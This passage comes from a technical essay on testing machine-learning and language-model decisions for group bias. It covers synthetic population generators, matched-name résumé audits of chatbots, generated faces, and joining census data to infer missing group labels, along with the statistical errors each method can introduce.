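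For group tests, AITEST deletes every arrow that points to the protected attribute, to keep the groups in the same proportions as in the training data. This can remove the correlation between group and savings, depending on the direction of the arrow between them. If the arrow runs from group to savings, AITEST first draws the group and then draws savings at that group's rate, 60% or 30%, so the gap of −30 points remains. If the only arrow runs from savings to group, AITEST deletes it, so the two columns become independent and the gap disappears.

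When savings is a number, the arrow can only run from group to savings, because AITEST does not record arrows from numbers to categories. When both columns are categories, as in the loan example, the arrow could run in either direction.

The correlation can also weaken later in the process. A numerical column may have several arrows pointing to it, but AITEST draws its values using one of them and only checks that the values fall within the ranges the others allow. If it draws savings using occupation rather than group, the gap in savings between groups remains only to the extent that occupation differs between them.

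Saha and colleagues compared disparate impact ratios on real test data with those on the same number of generated rows. They held back 30% or 20% of each dataset for testing.

| Dataset and model | Held back | Ratio on real data | Ratio on generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 30% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Adult, random forest | 20% | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Adult, decision tree | 30% | 0.41 | 0.76 |
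| Adult, decision tree | 20% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| German Credit, random forest | 30% | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| German Credit, random forest | 20% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| German Credit, decision tree | 30% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| German Credit, decision tree | 20% | 1.01 | 0.94 |

Saha and colleagues count the Adult results as a success because all four generated ratios are below 0.8, a common threshold for disparate impact. But the generated data greatly understate the disparity in the real Adult data, and somewhat overstate it in German Credit. Out-of-range values cannot explain the error on Adult, because a separate check of 1,000 generated rows found none outside the ranges in the original data. Most of the missing disparity was probably lost because the generated data did not preserve the correlations in the real data.

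The real Adult ratios also help interpret the Themis results. All four ordinary models that Galhotra and colleagues trained on Adult had group scores for sex below 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and samples, but low Themis scores alongside the real ratios are what we would expect if the models relied mainly on features correlated with sex.

In another experiment, Saha and colleagues changed the ratio of men to women in the generated data. This should hardly affect disparate impact, which does not depend on the sizes of the groups. Yet disparate impact for a decision tree trained on Adult ranged from 0.77 to 0.91, compared with 0.41 on real data. It was above 0.8 in three of the five runs, so the test would have missed the disparity in those runs. On the Car dataset, disparate impact was 1.14 on real data, 0.24 on generated data with equal numbers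 of men and women, and 3.68 with twice as many women as men. Saha and colleagues treat the 0.24 as discrimination that did not show up in the original test data. But the disparity reversed when the proportion of women changed, which suggests that the 0.24 was mostly noise.

They also argue that small departures from the training distribution help find more faults. That is reasonable when searching for individual violations, where any genuine example counts, but in a group test a departure from the distribution is an error. AITEST also needs training data that already include the protected attribute, so it can help a tester who has labelled records but wants more or different ones, but it can't help a bank that never recorded race.

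### TestSGD and small changes to real records

Zhang and colleagues built TestSGD to find groups that nobody had thought to check, such as men over 40 from certain ethnic groups. It takes the training data and a list of sensitive attributes, and forms simple rules for each attribute, such as "race is Asian or Black" or "age is between 40 and 60". It then combines rules for different attributes. Each combination divides people into those who satisfy all its rules and everyone else. TestSGD keeps only combinations that cover at least 5% of the records, and computes the absolute gap in favourable-decision rates between people inside and outside each group.

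TestSGD generates each input by picking a real record from the relevant side and changing one non-sensitive field, by 1 for a whole number or 0.01 for a decimal. Because the new rows start from real records, they keep most of the correlations between the group and the other fields. In the loan example, about 60% of the rows in group a and 30% in group b would still have high savings, so the test would find the gap.

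TestSGD draws at least 1,000 rows for the group being tested and at least 1,000 for everyone else, and stops when the combined margin of error is at most 5 points. In one example, an income model gave the favourable prediction to 283 of 1,000 rows for white men aged 40 to 59 and to 91 of 1,000 for everyone else, a gap of 19.2 points. The margins on the two rates are 2.8 and 1.8 points, which TestSGD adds to get 4.6. Each margin holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, confidence. TestSGD's stopping rule is more rigorous than the one in Themis, which does not account for the error in the difference.

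The margin doesn't account for how few real people the generated rows may be based on. The version of German Credit that Zhang and colleagues used has 600 records, so a group that just meets the 5% threshold contains 30 people, which gives a margin of about 16 points at a 30% approval rate. TestSGD could turn those 30 people into 1,000 slightly different rows and report a margin of 2.8 points. But the extra rows contain no new information about the population, and the smaller margin only describes how well the 1,000 rows represent all the possible variations on the same 30 people.

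Zhang and colleagues tested eight models and found a large gap in some of them:

- On COMPAS, the model predicted a high risk of reoffending for 21% of men aged 40 or over whose race was recorded as Hispanic or "other", and for 83% of everyone else.
- On a dataset of US communities, the model predicted high violent crime for 84% of places that were at most 80% white and where at least 40% of women were divorced, against 23% of other places.
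- On a bank's marketing data, the model predicted that 3% of clients aged 10 to 89 would open a deposit account, against 42% of the rest.

The marketing result compares nearly all of the bank's clients with the few who are 90 or older. The 5% threshold applies to the group that satisfies the rules but not to the people outside it, so it did not rule out this comparison.

TestSGD reports the largest gaps among many candidates, 1,590 on COMPAS and 13,282 on the community data, but its confidence level holds only for one combination of rules chosen in advance. The largest of thousands of estimates is likely to be too high, though sampling error alone could hardly produce a gap of 60 points. A tester could treat these gaps as hypotheses and measure them again on records that TestSGD has not used.

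### FairSquare, VeriFair and populations written as programs

A tester can describe an artificial population instead of altering real records. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) does this with a population model, a short program that generates one random person each time it runs. Unlike a schema, a population model can make one attribute depend on another. In the loan example, it would pick group a or b with equal probability, then assign high savings with probability 0.6 in group a and 0.3 in group b.

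Their tool, FairSquare, combines the population model and the decision program into a single logical formula, which defines a region in a space with one dimension for each random quantity. The volume of such a region, with likelier points counting for more, is a probability, such as the probability that a minority applicant gets hired. FairSquare fills the region with boxes whose volumes it can calculate, and does the same for the space outside it. This gives lower and upper bounds on each probability, and therefore on the ratio between the groups' rates. The bounds get closer as FairSquare adds boxes, and it stops when both are on the same side of the fairness threshold. FairSquare calculates these bounds without sampling people, so its answer is a proof with no sampling error.

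In FairSquare's introductory example, a hiring program uses an applicant's college ranking and years of experience but not ethnicity. In the population model, minority applicants attend worse-ranked colleges on average. FairSquare proves that the minority hiring rate is less than 90% of the rate for others. When the program is changed to give experience more weight, FairSquare proves that the ratio is above 90%.

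Albarghouthi and colleagues then ran FairSquare on 13 classifiers, most of them trained directly on a popular income dataset and two modified to favour women. They combined each classifier with three population models derived from the same data. One model draws every attribute independently. The others are Bayesian networks, which let attributes depend on one another, and one of these also requires a certain inequality to hold between two attributes. FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems within its time limits, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair at a threshold of 0.85. Albarghouthi and colleagues call the independent model "a trivial case" in which all programs will be fair, and use it as a baseline. (Strictly, this holds only for programs that don't use sex.)

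VeriFair, a later tool, solved all 39 problems. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, report that all 13 classifiers are fair when the attributes are independent, but that 7 of the 13 are unfair under each Bayesian network. The classifiers are the same in every case, so the verdict depends on whether the artificial people have correlated attributes, as in the loan example.

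VeriFair draws random people from the population model and runs the classifier on them, so it works on much larger models than FairSquare. It also corrects a statistical weakness in Themis and TestSGD. The usual formula for a margin of error assumes that the tester has fixed the number of inputs in advance. A tool that keeps checking the margin and stops as soon as it looks small enough has many chances to stop when the margin looks small only by chance, so it is wrong more often than its confidence level implies. VeriFair uses a bound that remains valid however often the tool checks. However, it may never finish if the true ratio exactly equals the threshold. On a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs, it ran for 96 hours without an answer when the threshold was almost equal to the true ratio.

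In the experiments on the 13 classifiers, VeriFair had at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of giving a wrong answer about the population model, but that bound does not cover differences between the model and the real population. Bastani and colleagues illustrate their method with a program that offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. Their population model gives everyone the same distribution of college rankings, with an average of 25. Men average 15 years of experience and women 10, both with a standard deviation of 5 years. About 98% of men and 84% of women then get offers, a ratio of 0.86, so the program passes a test with a threshold of 0.8. If women averaged 8 years instead, the ratio would be about 0.75 and the program would fail. A two-year error in one assumption would therefore change the result, and running VeriFair for longer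 would not reveal the error.

A good population model therefore needs accurate information about how attributes differ between groups. Bastani and colleagues write that testers can easily obtain such a model by fitting a statistical model to the data, but this requires data with group labels. In their sketch experiment, they knew every drawing's country of origin and trained one generator on dog drawings from the United States and another on dog drawings from elsewhere. Both generators produced only dogs, so the correct answer was always "dog" and VeriFair could test equal opportunity without separate outcome labels.

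*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), which reports an earlier stage of the FairSquare work, describes a scenario in which a government agency publishes a population model, perhaps derived from census data, and every organisation has to test its decision programs against it. An organisation could then test for group fairness without recording anyone's race. However, a census covers residents rather than the people who apply for a particular loan, and it may not contain the fields that a bank's model uses. An official model would make results comparable between banks, but it could misrepresent every bank's applicants.

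### Bias on Demand

Population models are safer to use in research that tests whether a method works, because the population can be fictional. Baumann and colleagues built Bias on Demand for this purpose in 2023 (reprinted in Baumann's 2025 thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). It generates datasets in which researchers set the strength of several kinds of bias, so they know exactly how much of each is present.

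A recent paper, *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), uses equations of the same kind for a fictional population of loan applicants. Each person has a group, a salary, a city zone and a hidden score, and the true outcome is favourable if the score is above a threshold. The salary is

$$\text{salary} = N - \beta \cdot \mathbb{1}[G=b]$$

where N is a random amount from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve often used for incomes, and the last term subtracts β from the salary of everyone in group b. Similar terms can lower group b's zone and score. This is historical bias: the groups really do differ, for instance because of past discrimination. The generator can then add measurement bias, which distorts the recorded values for one group while leaving the true ones alone.

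The two kinds of bias affect fairness measures differently. In the version of the loan example where 80% of high savers and 40% of low savers would repay, the records might wrongly show a random quarter of group b's good borrowers as defaulters. The equal opportunity difference would stay at −29 points, because the error removes approved and refused borrowers from the calculation in the same proportion. But the recorded false-positive rate in group b would rise from 12.5% to about 20%, so the average odds difference would shrink from −25 to −21 points. A tester with real data would see only the −21, while one with generated data would have both figures and could check whether a proposed correction recovers the true −25.

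*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which models bias with logical rules and probabilities, uses a simplified Bias on Demand generator in this way. Its datasets have 10,000 rows and only yes-or-no features. It merges two of the original settings because historical and measurement bias in the outcome label are mathematically equivalent in the generator. The two are also indistinguishable in real records that contain only the observed outcome. A lower recorded repayment rate in group b could mean that its members repaid less often or that the bank recorded their repayments badly. A researcher who generates the population knows which is the case, but a bank would have to find out from its records and customers.

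## Matched inputs that differ only in the sign of group membership

A résumé or a letter has no column for the applicant's group, so a language model can respond only to signs of it in the text, such as a first name, a pronoun or a stated age. A tester can take one text, write a version for each group that differs only in the sign, and compare the model's decisions. As with inputs generated from a schema, the tester assigns the group labels, so nobody has to record a real person's race.

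Economists developed this method, called a correspondence experiment, to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, and those with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so researchers have to vary the rest of the résumé or send the versions to different employers. With a language model, they can submit both versions in separate requests, and the model processes the second without access to the first.

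### From one text to a measured gap

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect, write or generate a set of base texts.
2. Insert each group's sign into every text, leaving the rest alone.
3. Run the model on every version with the same instructions.
4. Compute the favourable-decision rate for each group and subtract.
5. Compute a confidence interval that treats the versions of one text as a set.

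Take an invented example with 400 résumés, each in a version for group a and a version for group b. A model decides whom to invite to an interview:

| Decision on the two versions | Résumés |
|---|---|
| Both invited | 150 |
| Only version a invited | 28 |
| Only version b invited | 12 |
| Neither invited | 210 |

The model invites 178 of the a versions (44.5%) and 162 of the b versions (40.5%), so the statistical parity difference is −4 points. If u is the number of résumés invited only in version a, v the number invited only in version b, and n the number of résumés, the gap is (v − u)/n and its standard error is

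$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u + v - \frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

Here the standard error is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from −7.1 to −0.9. A tester who treated the versions as 800 unrelated applicants would get a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval from −10.8 to +2.8, and would conclude that the gap could be due to chance. Matching helps because most of the variation in decisions comes from differences between résumés, which cancel within a pair.

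Analyzing matched pairs can also understate the margin of error. Suppose the tester runs ten pairs of names through each résumé, for 4,000 pairs in all. If the same few résumés flip every time, the extra pairs add almost no information, but a formula that treats them as independent would shrink the margin from 3.1 points to about 1. To avoid this, the tester can average the ten differences for each résumé and compute the interval from the 400 averages. Reusing a few names causes a similar problem, since a test with two names per group provides little evidence about other names.

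The 40 résumés whose decision changed are also potential violations of individual fairness, but some of the changes may be noise, because many models give different answers to identical requests. If 30 of the 400 decisions changed when the tester ran version a twice, most of the 40 changes would be noise. Noise affects the gap of −4 points less, since random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out.

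### Discrim-eval

A language model can also write the base texts. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* to build Discrim-eval, a test from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They had the model list 96 kinds of decision and write a short case for each, with placeholders for age, race and gender. Each case was worded so that "yes" was the favourable answer. After reading the templates, they kept 70, on matters from mortgages and parole to refunds and dates. They dropped those about children to avoid cases such as a "90-year-old child". Filling the 70 templates with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts (70 × 9 × 3 × 5). In a second version, a name replaced the stated race and gender.

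Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability p that the model assigned to "yes" instead of counting yes and no answers. They converted p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and scored each group by its difference from white men aged 60. A score of +1 corresponds to a rise in probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. Log odds can therefore reveal a preference even when almost everyone gets a yes. But a reader cannot convert the score into a statistical parity difference without knowing the starting rates.

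Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. When names replaced stated demographics, the effects of race were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts, for example as bullet points or with typos, changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Warning the model that discrimination was illegal, or telling it to ignore demographics, reduced the average score to about 0.15, while the decisions still correlated at about 92% with the original ones.

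Human raters gave the prompts an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality, but well-written prompts need not describe a real population. Every age appears equally often in every scenario, including one about approving someone's enlistment. The test therefore includes recruits aged 100, and rejecting them increases the measured age discrimination. Averaging across scenarios also gives a decision about minting an NFT the same weight as one about a mortgage. The resulting average is useful for comparing models or instructions, but much less useful for predicting what any one lender's applicants would experience.

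### Hiring audits

Real applications make better base texts. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 applications that included both a résumé and a video interview, and transcribed the interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, titles and pronouns and removing details that might contradict the assigned race or gender, such as a mention of a husband. Eight language models then rated each version from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the racial gaps were smaller for the two Mistral models.

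*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent audit, covers 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It used invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, with four Black–white pairs per posting, and asked each model for a one-word decision on whether to arrange a phone screen. Its intervals were computed by repeatedly resampling whole postings, which keeps related pairs together. The table gives statistical parity differences for five of the models; a negative number means the model favoured white or male names.

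| Model | Black minus white, points | Women minus men, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +1.04 | +2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | +0.37 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.67 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.14 | −0.11 |

The two gaps for GPT-5.4-mini and the gender gap for Gemini are indistinguishable from zero. Across the panel, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white or male names. Its racial gap is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Gao and colleagues compare it with 1.6 points, the human gap after adjusting for employer and occupation. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. That model changed its decision on 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%, so most of the changes cancelled out.

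Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between models from 2023 and those from 2024 onwards, and suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well caused it. But they tested only one model from 2023, and Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured women and non-white people on Discrim-eval. The reversal may reflect differences between developers as much as between years. Recent GPT-5 models were also tested with reasoning switched off, whereas an employer might well leave it on.

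Other audits mostly agree that recent models slightly favour women. In Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, models chose between two candidates for a promotion, a university place or a loan, then chose again after the researchers swapped the gender labels. Most picked women slightly more often. The literature review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes higher scores for women as widespread, but also cites an experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields. For India, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that one study found models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, but another, which swapped names associated with gender, caste and region in interview transcripts, detected no significant effect.

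Which gender a model favours can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary for twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether the prompt described a busy recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, and a DeepSeek model favoured women for phone screens in the audit by Gao and colleagues. A model could therefore invite women slightly more often and still suggest paying them less. But the male versions in this experiment differed in more than name and pronoun, and those other differences account for much of the salary gap.

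### How context changes the gap

A few lines about the employer can produce a gap between groups where a simpler test finds almost none. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with the names changed, along with instructions not to discriminate. With a short description of the task, the gaps were close to zero. They then added the company's name, location and text about its culture from a public careers page. With Meta's text, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

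Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap that appeared favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity from Meta's careers page were the cause, but deleting them made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not help detect the problem. Karvonen and Marks checked 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

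Arithmetic may explain part of this instability. Suppose a name always adds 0.4 to the log odds of an interview. If a model invites half of all candidates, the name raises the rate from 50% to 60%. If it invites 97% of them, the name raises the rate only to 98%. The result of a yes-or-no test therefore depends on both the strength of the preference and the number of borderline candidates, so anything in the prompt that makes the model stricter or more lenient will change it. In the selective condition, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so Karvonen and Marks had to replace it with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But arithmetic can't explain why the gaps always ran the same way, so the models must have had some preference to begin with.

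An employer should therefore test with its own instructions, job descriptions and selection rate. Even the tests by Karvonen and Marks typically left out detailed job descriptions, which any real screening would include.

When a test asks a model to choose between two candidates, the order in which they appear often affects the choice. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects. A tester can cancel an order preference by running each pair in both orders. Ties are harder to handle, because the measured gap between groups depends on whether the tester drops them, splits them or forces the model to choose.

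### Users of a chatbot

The group membership being varied may also be the user's. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a test for whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names, and it still runs a version of it. In the version described in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, the user first gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then makes a request, for example for a fairy tale. The responses contain no favourable decision to count, so GPT-4o, an older model, rates whether they differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. OpenAI found these ratings consistent with those of human raters.

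The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the difference in practice. That factor may not hold for a new model, which is likely to look less biased than it is because its own failures may occur on different prompts. The test also sends every prompt as both Brian and Ashley, whereas real men and women ask for different things. If a chatbot gave worse answers about childcare than about cars, women might get worse service on average, and this test would not detect it.

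### Generated faces

In a photograph, the signs of group membership are part of the face, so the tester cannot just replace a word. *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms* (Balakrishnan et al., 2020) used an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Human annotators recorded attributes such as skin tone, gender, age and hair length for a sample of generated faces. The researchers used these labels to work out how to adjust the numbers so that one attribute changed while the others stayed roughly fixed. They then generated series of matched faces, such as the same face with gradually darker skin, and had people annotate these faces too, to check which attributes had actually changed.

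Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the error rates of systems that classify faces by gender. The annotators supplied both the outcome labels and the group labels. A traditional analysis of real photographs suggested bias by gender and skin colour, while an analysis of the matched faces suggested bias by gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

Both results can be right. A classifier might use short hair as evidence that a person is a man, in a population where darker-skinned women wear their hair short more often. Changing only the skin tone in a photograph would then have no effect, so the matched test would identify hair length as the cause of the errors. The classifier would still misclassify darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned women. A developer who wants to fix the classifier needs to know about the hair, while a regulator who wants to know which groups are misclassified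 more often needs the results from real photographs.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) extended the method to face recognition, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Generated people have no true identity, so the outcome labels came from human observers, who judged how alike the faces were. The dataset has 48,000 pairs of images and 555,000 human annotations. All three research models they tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces. However, if people are worse at telling some faces apart, their errors enter the outcome labels.

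Newer image tests use whole scenes. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) generated sets of very similar pictures that varied the person's gender (man or woman) and race (Black or white), then asked models that accept both images and text questions about them. The answers differed significantly by perceived race and gender. Howard and colleagues (2024) built a much larger collection of 171,000 image-caption pairs to study combinations of race, gender and physical characteristics. Both collections depend on the image generator changing only the person, which is hard to guarantee. If it also made the clothes smarter or the room darker, part of the measured gap would come from those changes.

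### What a name signals

A name conveys more than race or gender. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that names also convey education, income and citizenship, and a first name often indicates a person's age. A model that rates Emily above Lakisha might be responding to class. Names also differ in how often they appear in the model's training text and in how many tokens the model splits them into, and both differences can affect its output.

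One response is to use many names, so that no single name's associations dominate. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group and put none of them on more than 12 résumés. This averages out the peculiarities of individual names, but it cannot remove an association with class that most of a group's names share. Gaebler and colleagues chose the twenty most distinctive names for each group from a North Carolina voter file, using a statistical model that predicted race and gender. A very distinctive name makes race clearer but may be less typical of the group.

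Another approach is to state the group outright, as in the first version of Discrim-eval. "A Black woman" doesn't explicitly indicate income, but few real applications are written that way, and the phrase may trigger whatever a developer has trained the model to do when race is mentioned. That training might explain why Discrim-eval found stronger effects with stated groups than with names, or the model may not have associated the names with the intended groups.

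Testers can check the second possibility by asking the model to guess the applicant's race and gender. In most of the checks by Gaebler and colleagues, the guess matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Keita and colleagues ran a similar check on résumés that combined names with affiliations and languages. Four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, the Native American ones 48% and the white ones only 8%, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and white versions is then closer to comparing an applicant whose race is marked with one whose race is not. The check also can't show that a model infers race when nobody asks it to.

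The names may also be too well known. Gao and colleagues took them from the lists used in famous experiments on human employers, and the paper on one of those experiments has Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal in its title. Any model trained on much of the internet will have been trained on discussions of discrimination that include these names, so it might treat them as a sign of a test. Gao and colleagues report no result that rules this out.

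Adding more signs of group membership makes the group clearer, but it can also change other relevant details. Besides names and pronouns, Keita and colleagues gave the female versions words such as "empathetic" and "people manager", and the male versions words such as "decisive" and "technical lead". An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, they crossed the two kinds of sign in 300 of the résumés, so that some applicants had a man's name with female-coded wording and others had a woman's name with male-coded wording. The male-coded wording raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and prompt. The man's name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Where their effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the total gap. The female titles included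 "Mrs.", which also reveals that a woman is married, though this affected the salary estimates of only one model.

Karvonen and Marks faced the same problem when they used colleges as the sign. They left names off the résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige, so Karvonen and Marks examined the models' internal activity. Using the Discrim-eval prompts, they found the pattern that distinguishes Black from white people and a similar one for gender, then held both at a neutral midpoint while the models processed the résumés. The gap mostly disappeared. This is much better evidence that the models were responding to race than any choice of colleges could provide, although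 the pattern might include things the models associate with race, such as class. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have.

### The effect of a signal and the disparity among real applicants

Even a perfect sign of race would not make a matched test measure the disparity among real applicants. Let x stand for everything in an application except the sign of the group. The statistical parity difference on real applicants then splits into two parts:

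$$\text{SPD} = \sum_x \big[P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid x, b) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid x, a)\big] P(x \mid b) + \sum_x P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid x, a)\big[P(x \mid b) - P(x \mid a)\big]$$

The first part is the effect of the sign on applications from group b. A matched test estimates this effect if the base texts resemble those applications. The second part comes from differences between the groups' applications. Matching sets this part to zero by design, just as drawing the other fields independently of the group does for tables.

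Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications from the groups in the loan example, where 60% of a and 30% of b have high savings. Under a name from group a, the model approves 90% of high savers and 10% of low savers. Under a name from group b, it approves 95% and 15%. A matched test would find a gap of +5 points in favour of b. Among real applicants, the model would approve 58% of a and 39% of b, a gap of −19 points. Both gaps are correct, because the model slightly favours b among applicants with the same savings but approves a much smaller share of b overall.

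Gaebler and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's disparities on both matched and real applications, coding the real applicants' race and gender from their interview videos. On the matched applications, the model favoured minority applicants. Among the real applicants, white applicants passed more often when a pass required a rating of at least 4, but Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often when it required at least 5. With 801 people, the estimates are too imprecise to establish the direction of the disparity. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the real applications hardly changed the pass ratios, so the names were not producing most of the disparity. A statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

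Swapping names leaves out other signs of group membership, such as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), cited by Keita and colleagues, found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. A tester could also vary dialect, and then jobs, neighbourhoods and gaps in employment. But for each added feature, the tester needs to know how common it is in each group, just as with a population model.

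A matched test is the right tool for checking whether a model reacts to race, and real data alone would be a poor substitute. The problem arises when its result is used as a measure of disparity between groups. New York City's definition of test data for hiring audits appears broad enough to include matched résumés. In the bank example, running every application under both names would give approval rates of 46% for group a and 51% for group b, an impact ratio of 0.90 with a as the less favoured group. Among the real applicants, the ratio is 0.67 and the less favoured group is b.

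## Joining separate datasets to supply missing group labels

A matched test leaves out how the groups' real applications differ, and a bank that never recorded its applicants' groups cannot find those differences in its own files. A census may hold part of the missing information, because it records race alongside details the bank also collects, such as occupation. Ramineni and colleagues, whose work the loan example is based on, use a shared column like this, called the overlap variable, to join the two datasets into one artificial test set with group labels. The join does not identify anyone, because a published census table gives only the number of people from each group in each occupation. The tester learns how likely a professional is to belong to group b, but not whether a particular professional does.

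### The loan example, joined through occupation

This example uses 1,000 applicants from each group and the model that approves exactly the high savers. Half of the 2,000 applicants are professionals and half are manual workers. According to the bank's records, 70% of the professionals and 20% of the manual workers have high savings. According to the census, group b makes up 30% of professionals and 70% of manual workers. The example assumes for now that the census shares also hold for the applicants.

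The simplest way to combine these figures is to assume that savings and group are unrelated within each occupation. Then 70% of the 300 professionals in b and 20% of the 700 manual workers in b have high savings, giving 210 + 140 = 350 approvals. Group a gets 490 + 60 = 550. The estimated statistical parity difference is 35% − 55% = −20 percentage points, but the true difference is −30.

The table shows one way the real approvals could be distributed. It agrees with everything the bank and the census know.

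| | Group a | Group b | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals approved | 520 of 700 | 180 of 300 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Manual workers approved | 80 of 300 | 120 of 700 | 200 of 1,000 |
| All approved | 600 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 900 of 2,000 |

The bank can see only the last column, and the census adds only the group sizes. In both occupations, the share of high savers is lower in group b than in group a (60% against 74% among professionals, and 17% against 27% among manual workers). The join captures the disparity that comes from the groups having different jobs, but not the disparity between the groups within the same job.

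The size of the loss follows from a short calculation. Within an occupation, the covariance of decision and group is the share of people who are both approved and in b, minus the share there would be if the two were unrelated. For professionals it is 0.18 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.03, and for manual workers 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.02. The occupations are equally large, so the average, C, is −0.025. Compared with what the join assumes, the share of all applicants who are approved members of b changes by C, and the share who are approved members of a changes by −C. Dividing by the group shares p_b and p_a turns these into approval rates:

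$$\text{SPD}_{\text{true}} - \text{SPD}_{\text{joined}} = \frac{C}{p_b} + \frac{C}{p_a} = \frac{C}{p_a\,p_b}$$

The last step works because the two shares add up to 1. Here the result is −0.025 / 0.25, or −10 points, exactly the amount the join missed.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) derived the error in each group's rate in this form and pointed out that it vanishes when the overlap contains every input the model uses. Everyone with the same overlap values then gets the same decision, so among them the decision cannot covary with anything. A census that recorded savings as well as occupation would have given −30. The join is therefore most at risk of this error when the model relies on columns that only the bank has.

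The error could be much larger than 10 points and still be consistent with both datasets. The 700 high-saving professionals could include all 300 of b's professionals or none of them, and the 200 high-saving manual workers could all belong to b or all belong to a. Group b could therefore have anywhere from 0 to 500 of the 900 approvals, with group a getting the rest. This puts the statistical parity difference between −90 and +10 points, compared with −90 to +90 without occupation. The census data rule out a large disparity in favour of b but do not establish that b is at a disadvantage.

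### Three models of the missing link

To produce a single test set, a tester has to pick one joint distribution out of all those that fit. Ramineni and colleagues tried three ways of picking. Write o for the overlap variable, g for the group and x for the bank's other columns. The first model, independence given overlap, is the one in the worked example:

$$P(x, o, g) = P(o)\,P(x \mid o)\,P(g \mid o)$$

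If the bank and the census disagree about how common professionals are, it takes the average of their two figures as P(o).

The second model, marginal preservation, keeps one dataset unchanged. If the tester keeps the bank's, every bank record stays in the test set, and the generator randomly assigns it a group using the census rates for that person's occupation. When the overlap variable has the same distribution in both datasets, the two models are the same.

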